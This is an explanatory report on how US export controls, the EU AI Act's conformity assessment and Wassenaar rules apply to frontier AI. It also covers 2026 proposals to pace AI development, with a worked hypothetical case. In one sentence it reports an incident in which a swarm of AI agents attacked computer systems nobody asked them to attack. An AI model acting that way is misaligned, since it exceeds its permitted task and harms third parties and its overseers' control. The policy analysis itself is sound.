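# Export controls and conformity assessment for frontier AI: what US, EU and Wassenaar rules already cover

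## What export control and conformity assessment do

Export control is the law by which a state decides which goods, software and technology may leave its territory, where they may go and who may receive them. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before selling a product, that it meets legal requirements. Both are much older than modern AI. Seventeen states, including the United States, Japan and much of Western Europe, coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM from 1950 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from December 1995, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

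Three sets of rules concern AI most directly. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets conditions for putting AI on the European market. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states that agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items. Each state then controls the listed items under its own law. Laboratories, researchers and legislators are calling for further government powers over frontier AI, the most capable current models. How much of that would be new depends on what these rules already cover.

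### Export control: permission to send

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells US exporters to look first for their item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of an entry on the US control list. The entry gives the reasons for control, and these indicate which destinations need a licence. The parties to the deal and the intended end use can separately create a licence requirement, so a company may be free to send an item to one buyer but need permission to send the identical item to another. This process does not assess whether the item works well.

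The exporter first decides for itself whether it needs a licence, and bears the risk of getting it wrong. If it decides that it does, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One arm of BIS processes applications and drafts the rules, and another enforces them, according to the International Trade Administration, also part of the Commerce Department. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, against a statutory benchmark of 90, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

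BIS can send staff to inspect a buyer's premises. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before shipment. That is roughly one advance check for every 565 licence applications, though the applications are counted by calendar year. Licensing decisions must therefore rest largely on documents and on what the reviewing agencies already know about the buyer.

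Criminal violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Administrative fines can reach $374,474 per violation (the January 2025 figure, which BIS adjusts yearly for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction under the EAR and bars everyone else from exporting with it. This could hurt a company that depends on foreign sales more than a fine would. A temporary denial order takes effect without a prior hearing and lasts up to 180 days, with renewals.

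In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes that sum as the statutory maximum, which implies exports worth about $126 million. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. These are allegations, but the alleged route shows why a decision about the first destination may do little to control where goods end up.

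### Conformity assessment: proof before sale

Conformity assessment concerns the product and has little to do with who buys it. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from CEN, one of the European standards organisations, distinguishes between assessment by the manufacturer or supplier (first party), a purchaser or user (second party) and an independent body (third party). The methods include testing, inspection, audits and certification.

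For goods in general, EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for conformity assessment. The manufacturer analyses the risks during design and production, collects the evidence in a technical file, and in some cases assesses its own product, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*. In other cases it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer may choose any notified body with the right designation, whereas an applicant for an export licence cannot choose its licensing officer. The European Commission says the notified body must be impartial and competent and must keep what it learns confidential.

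A manufacturer can more easily show that its product complies by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification from one of the European standards organisations. Authorities then presume compliance. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to explain more in its file.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. "High-risk" covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, AI that is itself such a product (medical software, for example), and AI for a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists the requirements, which include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed,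 and markets it under its own name. It must complete the assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and repeat it after a substantial modification. The type of system determines whether an independent body must take part.

As of October 2026, no provider yet has to complete this assessment under the Act. An amendment of July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, the dates now given in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The recitals of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and national assessment frameworks, both of which the assessment depends on.

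National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies can build into many products. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same ceiling, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Authorities can also withdraw a system from the market or recall it.

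The maximum US administrative fine rises with the value of the transaction, while the maximum EU fine rises with the company's turnover. A US exporter could be fined up to $20 million for a $10 million shipment. Under the EU rules, a group with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, even if the offending product earned almost nothing.

Export control and conformity assessment both consider how a product will be used. A US licensing officer considers what a particular buyer will do with the item, so even an excellent product can fail to get an export licence. Under the AI Act, the provider states an "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the system's classification follows from that statement. A product's conformity does not prevent a dangerous customer from buying it. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if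 they put their systems or models on the EU market. The European Commission explains that the Act does not cover research and development before release, whereas a US company may need a licence to send a prototype abroad even if it never means to sell it.

### What a rule can attach to

"AI" is too vague to license or certify, so legislators have to pick something more definite. The six main candidates are chips, a data centre's computing power, model weights, remote access to a model, a training run, and a finished product.

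Chips are the simplest case because officials can count them and read their performance off a data sheet. US rules use performance thresholds, and the chips they restrict fall under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version of these controls and cites the advantage that they operate at the border, before a buyer has built up a dangerous stock.

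*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that US chip controls depend on abilities they do not supply: verifying the end user and end use after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power through cloud services or by pooling weaker chips. BIS's 1,786 post-shipment visits weaken that criticism slightly, but a visitor can confirm that a chip is in its rack and learn almost nothing about who is logged in to it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) group the missing checks by what they would establish, which is where the chips are, who is using them and for what purpose. They look for methods that could be in place within about a year. Their candidates for carrying out the checks include accredited third-party auditors, which would give export control something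 like a notified body.

The owner of a data centre can rent its computing power to a customer in another country. The customer then benefits from the chips while they stay at the location the exporter declared.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the working model. They are stored as a set of files, and copying them leaves the original intact. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, or alter it, without the developer's help. A model is closed-weight if the developer keeps the weights to itself, and open-weight if the developer lets anyone download them. An export licence can do little to restrict access to weights that anyone can download.

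With remote access, a customer sends a request over a network and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights. The developer can monitor the traffic or cut the customer off, which it cannot do once someone else has a copy of the weights. A rule written for exports of goods or files does not obviously fit such a service.

A training run is an activity that need not move anything across a border or produce anything for sale. A rule can apply to it based on the amount of computation it uses.

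The European Commission notes that AI models are components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The company that sells the product people use is often not the company that trained the model inside it, so a rule that covers one may not cover the other.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how US export control spread from chips to model weights and then to models. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government later withdrew it. In June 2026, official letters restricted access to two models from a single company. Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act still applies only to the finished product.

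### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Training compute is a total, like distance, whereas a chip's performance is a rate, like speed. A single chip that carries out 10^15 operations a second would need about 9,500 years to reach 3 x 10^26. Two thousand such chips would need almost five years, and 50,000 about ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time, until data arrives or other chips finish.

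Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. It is a rough measure of what the model can do, and the AI Act allows for that. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its label for the dangers particular to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission may set the presumption aside if the provider shows that its model is not among the most advanced, and it may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

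### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a US developer trains a closed-weight model with 3 x 10^26 operations. It sells remote access to the model in Germany and wants to keep a copy of the weights on servers in Ireland. Separately, a supplier ships 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents some of them to a Chinese-owned company. A German firm builds a recruitment tool on the developer's model.

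| What a rule can attach to | Questions in the case |
|---|---|
| Chips | Does the supplier need a US licence to send the H200s to Malaysia? Does it matter who owns the data centre, or who will rent from it? |
| Computing power | May the data centre rent chips to the Chinese-owned company? If someone needs permission, who has to ask for it? Does the tenant's purpose change the answer? |
| Model weights | Does the developer need a US licence to put a copy in Ireland? Would it have needed one in 2025? |
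| Remote access | Is selling access to German customers an export? Could the US government stop the service once it is running? |
| Training run | What follows from the figure of 3 x 10^26, in the United States and in the EU? |
| Finished product | Must the German firm put its recruitment tool through a conformity assessment, and by what date? May it do the work itself? What does the developer owe it? |

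Other questions concern governments more than companies. Are any of these items on a Wassenaar list? If not, could willing states jointly control them over Russia's objection? If every company in the case obeyed every rule that applies to it, how much of what laboratories, researchers and legislators are asking for would governments already have?

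## What is being asked of governments

Most current demands date from the second half of 2026, and several come from companies that new rules would bind. Nearly all are addressed to the US government. The European Commission already has powers over general-purpose models.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet calling for one. Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

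Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because models increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he added an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

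OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Meanwhile, members of both parties in Congress were pressing for tighter controls on chips.

Between them, these people make seven demands. In the table, "not settled" means the proposals differ or leave the point to a future law.

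| Demand | What a rule would cover | When it would apply | Who would decide | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced computing from adversaries | Chips, chipmaking equipment and remote use of chips | Before shipment or rental | Congress through a ban, or the Commerce Department case by case | No sale or no access |
| Keep the strongest models' weights from theft or transfer | Weights, secret training methods, and copying through a model's answers | From training onwards | Not settled | Not settled |
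| Independent assessment before release | New frontier models | Before release | A government agency or a licensed tester | The government blocks the release |
| Oversight of training and internal use | Training runs and a company's own use of its models | Before training and throughout | Evaluators report from inside the company; who acts on the reports is not settled | A block on training |
| A power to slow or halt development | Use of a new model to build the next one; models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | For 60 to 90 days after training, and at set levels of capability | A qualified agency | A longer wait, or a block on training or use |
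| Incident reporting | Safety incidents | Soon after the incident | A government office receives the reports | Not settled |
| An international arrangement with verification that no single state can block | The speed of frontier development in many countries | Prepared before anyone needs it | Not settled | Loss of trade, in one proposal |

### Computing power and model weights

Lawmakers who want tighter chip controls complain that the Commerce Department approves too many sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

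The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The law would require the department to refuse licences, rather than merely allow it to. The Act's supporters hope to attach this language to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House favour adding chip restrictions of some kind.

Amodei supports this bill and two others, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants to stop shipments of chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. He argues that a secure lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

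In the hypothetical case, the H200s go to Malaysia, where a Chinese-owned company rents some of them. A ban on sales to China would not affect that arrangement. A ban on remote access might end it, depending on whether the ban applies to Chinese-owned companies or only to users in China.

Amodei asks for protection of model weights and confidential information about algorithms. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* shows that he had already asked for much of this in September.

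Transfer, theft and distillation require different laws. A developer that wants to keep a copy of its weights in Ireland can apply for permission. Thieves won't apply, so protecting against theft requires a law that makes developers secure their weights, whether or not they export anything. Distillation uses a model's answers rather than its weights, and a paying customer can collect those answers, so a rule against it would have to cover the service that provides them.

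Securing model weights takes time. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights.

### Assessment before release and oversight of training

Amodei's outline would make testing compulsory for the most advanced models. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe. Licensed testers would resemble the notified bodies of EU product law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a similar blocking power in September. Their draft combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws.

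Product law usually applies when something goes on sale. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. This matters because a company could do a great deal with a model it never sells, including building a better one.

Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators to check what happens between assessments. These are people from an outside organisation who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed.

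thezvi supports the idea but says the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. He has a similar worry about written risk assessments. In his view a company could easily give the regulator one document and work from another, and he accuses Anthropic of doing so under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A law that asked only for a report could therefore change very little.

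OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. This comes close to asking for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But OpenAI would require the argument before there is a finished system to test, so the evidence would have to come from earlier models and the quality of the developer's monitoring.

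OpenAI's first proposed threshold concerns whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. It takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI names neither an enforcer nor a penalty, and its proposal would need both before it could become law.

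### A power to slow or halt development

The most specific demand in Amodei's outline is a waiting period. A company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The wait would apply to research, so the developer in the invented case could sell access to the model in Germany on the first day but could not yet use it to develop its successor.

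Anthropic's version of the wait lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. A company acting alone has reason to keep the wait short. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called his company's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait could use up most of a laboratory's lead unless its competitors had to wait too.

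Amodei's last principle ties the pace of development to progress on safety. If a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't kept up, the government could block its training or use. The June 2026 order, which took two Anthropic models offline for several weeks according to Fortune (2026), concerned models already in use. The power Amodei proposes would also cover models still in training.

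Critics who want stronger rules doubt that this would slow things much. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The arithmetic partly supports him. If training took no time at all, a 90-day wait would still allow four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait six. The agency could reduce those numbers by using its power to extend the wait, so the effect depends heavily on how willing it would be to do that.

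Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban rather than pacing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

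Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's September essay. However, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could still use those abilities internally, where Amodei sees the danger of recursive self-improvement.

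### Incident reporting

The least disputed demand is a reporting duty, though its supporters would send the reports to different recipients. Amodei's evaluators would report incidents from inside the company. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory reporting and wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. US Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

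A failed Utah bill, HB 286, illustrates the detail such a law needs. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had the heaviest duties, including reporting safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold. The model in the invented case uses 3 x 10^26 operations, three times that threshold.

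The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws stand. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

### An international arrangement

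The signatories of the July letter asked for an international effort. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones while taking the problem of verification seriously. A promise to slow down is worth little if rivals cannot check it. An arrangement that one unwilling government can veto is also weak, because that government may be the one with the most to gain from continuing.

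*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed "jurisdictional certification" as a way around the veto. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets international standards, and national regulators would supervise individual companies. Other countries could ban imports of goods that have AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to that country. A country might have to enforce both restrictions to keep its own certificate. The proposal is based on existing international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

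The proposal combines the two kinds of law that concern AI most directly. As in conformity assessment, market access depends on proof of compliance, but here the proof concerns a country's regulators. The penalty comes from export control. If Malaysia had no certificate, the H200s in the hypothetical case could not go there, whoever rented them. If the United States had none, the German firm could not build its recruitment tool on the American developer's model. The other countries could go ahead even if one refused to join.

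The import ban would be much harder to enforce than the export ban. Customs officers can count chips, but they cannot tell from a machine part whether its designer used an AI model from an uncertified country. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by calling it military. The threat of exclusion works best against countries that need foreign chips and customers. A large economy with its own chip industry might accept the loss and form a rival bloc.

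The standards also face a more basic problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose. Writing about Amodei's plan, they warned that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The same objection would apply to a certificate for a whole country, and a mistake would affect every company there.

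Later proposals take up parts of the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concentrates on chips. According to The Decoder, Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, envisages an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies. Such an alliance would exclude an autocracy for its form of government, whereas under Trager's scheme it could earn a certificate by meeting the standards. The Chinese newspaper Global Times has already objected to Amodei's milder September essay, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

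### Opposition to new rules

President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. His administration has also opposed state legislation. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that the public would be at risk if even one company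 broke its promises.

Some opponents distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large laboratories, which can afford the lawyers, to write the rules and keep smaller competitors out.

Others want regulation but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block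 a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. If Bullock is right, the company has lobbied for a much narrower power than its chief executive describes.

The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". If so, the government would not need a new power from Congress. The claim is hard to assess in general terms because the power to stop a shipment of chips does not automatically include the power to stop a domestic training run.

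## How to tell whether something needs a US export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, gives the Commerce Department power over exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country that change the item's user or use. A developer that trains a model on its own chips in Texas and releases no controlled technology to foreigners has done none of these.

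BIS's *Part 732* sets out 29 steps for an exporter to follow, but five facts determine the result: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The steps take the exporter through ten general prohibitions. Three cover particular items going to particular places. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with a banned buyer or supporting a weapons programme, and generally apply to everything under the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. A company whose product fits no list entry therefore still needs to check these seven before shipping.

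### Is the item subject to the EAR?

Under BIS's *Part 734* (text of 17 August 2026), the EAR cover all items in the United States, including goods in transit to another country, and all US-origin items wherever they are. A box of pencils in Ohio is therefore subject to the EAR, which means BIS has jurisdiction over it, but not that it needs a licence. The EAR do not cover items that another agency alone controls, such as weapons on the State Department's munitions list.

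US law can also cover items made abroad, because of either what they contain or how they were made. Under the de minimis rule, which deals with content, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled US components or software make up more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and North Korea. For example, a German-built server worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled US components falls under this rule if it goes to Iran, but not if it goes to Brazil. Some items have no minimum, so a single controlled US integrated circuit can bring a foreign chipmaking machine bound for China under the EAR.

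The foreign direct product rules depend on how an item was made. An item with no US parts may still be the "direct product" of US technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The August text contains eleven of these rules, each combining a set of products with a set of destinations, buyers or uses. Under some of them, a foreign-made part is subject to the EAR when a particular company on the Entity List orders it, but not when that company's competitor does.

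The rule for advanced chips, as it stood in August, covers every destination. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes the H200s in the invented case and ships them straight to Malaysia. They are subject to the EAR if any essential machine in the factory, including testing equipment, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. The chips can therefore be subject to the EAR even if their US content is below 25%. Complying with Taiwanese or Malaysian law is no defence.

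### Published models, foreign employees and encrypted copies

Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, "published" means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting on a public website is enough. BIS makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, but not for powerful AI models.

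A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the EAR, however capable the model is. In the invented case, the weights would remain subject to the EAR if the developer kept them secret. Sending them only to approved researchers who promise not to share them would not count as publication. Some open-weight models come with terms that forbid certain uses but may still let people pass the weights on, and a developer that relies on the exclusion should check that its terms allow this.

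Results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A result loses this exclusion once a company decides to keep it proprietary. A laboratory's secret training methods are therefore subject to the EAR, even though similar methods in a public paper are not.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee. A conversation, an email or a look at a screen can be a release if it reveals the technology. A company that would need a licence to send a chip design to China also needs one to show that design to a Chinese engineer in California. If the engineer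 has since become a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada instead. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

However, BIS does not count sending unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if the data stay encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets certain standards, no third party gets the means to decrypt them, and nobody intentionally stores them in a Group D:5 country. An encrypted backup of the weights in Ireland could qualify, but a working copy probably could not, because the Irish servers would have to decrypt it to run the model. Passwords and decryption keys need the same permission as the technology they unlock if the person handing them over knows this will lead to an unauthorised release.

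### Which entry describes it?

Once an exporter knows that an item is subject to the EAR, it looks for the matching ECCN. In the ECCN 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. The exporter may classify the item itself or ask BIS, which must answer.

If no entry fits, the item is EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list. An EAR99 item may still need a licence because of its buyer, its use or an embargo, which companies often overlook.

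To keep the list up to date with new technology, section 1758 of the 2018 Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817) requires several government departments to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also allow a period for public comment. BIS must then require a licence for exports to, at least, countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose the control to the relevant international groups, such as Wassenaar. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the Commerce Department may decide whether to keep it as a US-only control.

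In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. Very few AI entries followed. One, in January 2020, covered software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and similar images. BIS put it in the 0Y521 series for temporary controls.

Machine learning is hard to control through a list, partly because an entry has to describe a definite item and "machine learning" describes thousands of ordinary programs. Much of the knowledge was also already in public papers, which the EAR do not cover, and foreign laboratories had it too.

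BIS can also act more quickly under its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813, which let it control items, end uses and foreign parties. Section 4821 exempts its rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so an administration has little reason to use section 4817. For example, BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026 that was due to take effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

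### Does the destination need a licence?

The exporter checks the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, on the Country Chart, a table of destinations and reasons for control. An X where the destination and a reason meet means that the item needs a licence unless an exception applies. Some entries name the destinations directly instead of relying on the chart. The chart does not cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which are subject to separate, stricter rules.

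Whether an item needs a licence depends on its final destination. Chips that pass through Singapore on their way to Malaysia are an export to Malaysia, so an exporter who checks only the rules for Singapore may get the wrong answer.

The licence requirements for advanced chips changed on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these chips now need a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. For those five countries, the rule exempts certain sales to companies with US headquarters or a US parent. The supplier in the invented case needs a licence for Malaysia unless its customer qualifies for that exemption.

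### Who will receive it?

The exporter must check every party to the deal, including intermediaries. If any of them is under a denial order, the exporter cannot use a licence exception, and BIS rarely gives special permission. BIS sets licence requirements separately for each company on the Entity List, and these often cover everything subject to the EAR.

Until September 2025, these requirements did not apply to an unlisted subsidiary, even if a listed company owned all of it. Under the affiliates rule introduced that month, Entity List restrictions automatically apply to any entity in which one or more listed companies own a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). The rule also covers entities owned by parties on the list of military end users or by some parties under US sanctions.

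The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of another company, which together reach the 50% threshold. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the rule covers the third, even though the listed company indirectly owns only a quarter of it. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a company is not covered if a listed company appoints its whole board but owns only 49% of it. The rule does not cover US companies.

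If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner under those restrictions has the smaller stake (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). An exporter that knows of a listed owner but not the size of its stake must find out or apply for a licence.

None of this is currently in force. The United States suspended the rule in November 2025 under a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, the day to which the two countries had extended their truce. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect that day, but according to the official summary the suspension runs "through" it, so anyone shipping on 10 January should check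 with BIS. The suspended provisions can appear to be in force because the online EAR print them in full, with the suspension in a note at the end.

Suppose two companies on the Entity List owned 30% and 20% of the Malaysian data centre. Their ownership alone would not place the data centre under Entity List restrictions today. If the rule returned unchanged, their combined 50% stake would do so, and the supplier would have to meet those restrictions as well as the licence requirement for Malaysia. The timing of any return depends at least as much on trade negotiations as on the security risk.

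### What will they use it for, and what does the exporter know?

Part 744 of the EAR restricts certain end uses, in many cases regardless of the item's classification. These include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some military intelligence work. The November 2026 rule added a restriction on data centres that give companies from restricted countries access to large amounts of computing power. US persons also may not support specified weapons and military intelligence activities through services, finance or transport, even if nothing is exported or every item involved is foreign.

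Many of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the relevant facts. The EAR definition includes awareness that those facts are highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts. It calls deliberate avoidance "self-blinding" and gives the example of salespeople who tell customers not to discuss the end use. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

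An exporter may normally rely on what its customer says unless there is a red flag, a circumstance that should make it suspicious. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, a buyer who turns down routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. Other examples are more relevant to the chip trade, such as an order for advanced computing equipment from a distributor that cannot say who will own it, or from a new company that shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List. Under the November rule, it is also a red flag if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers.

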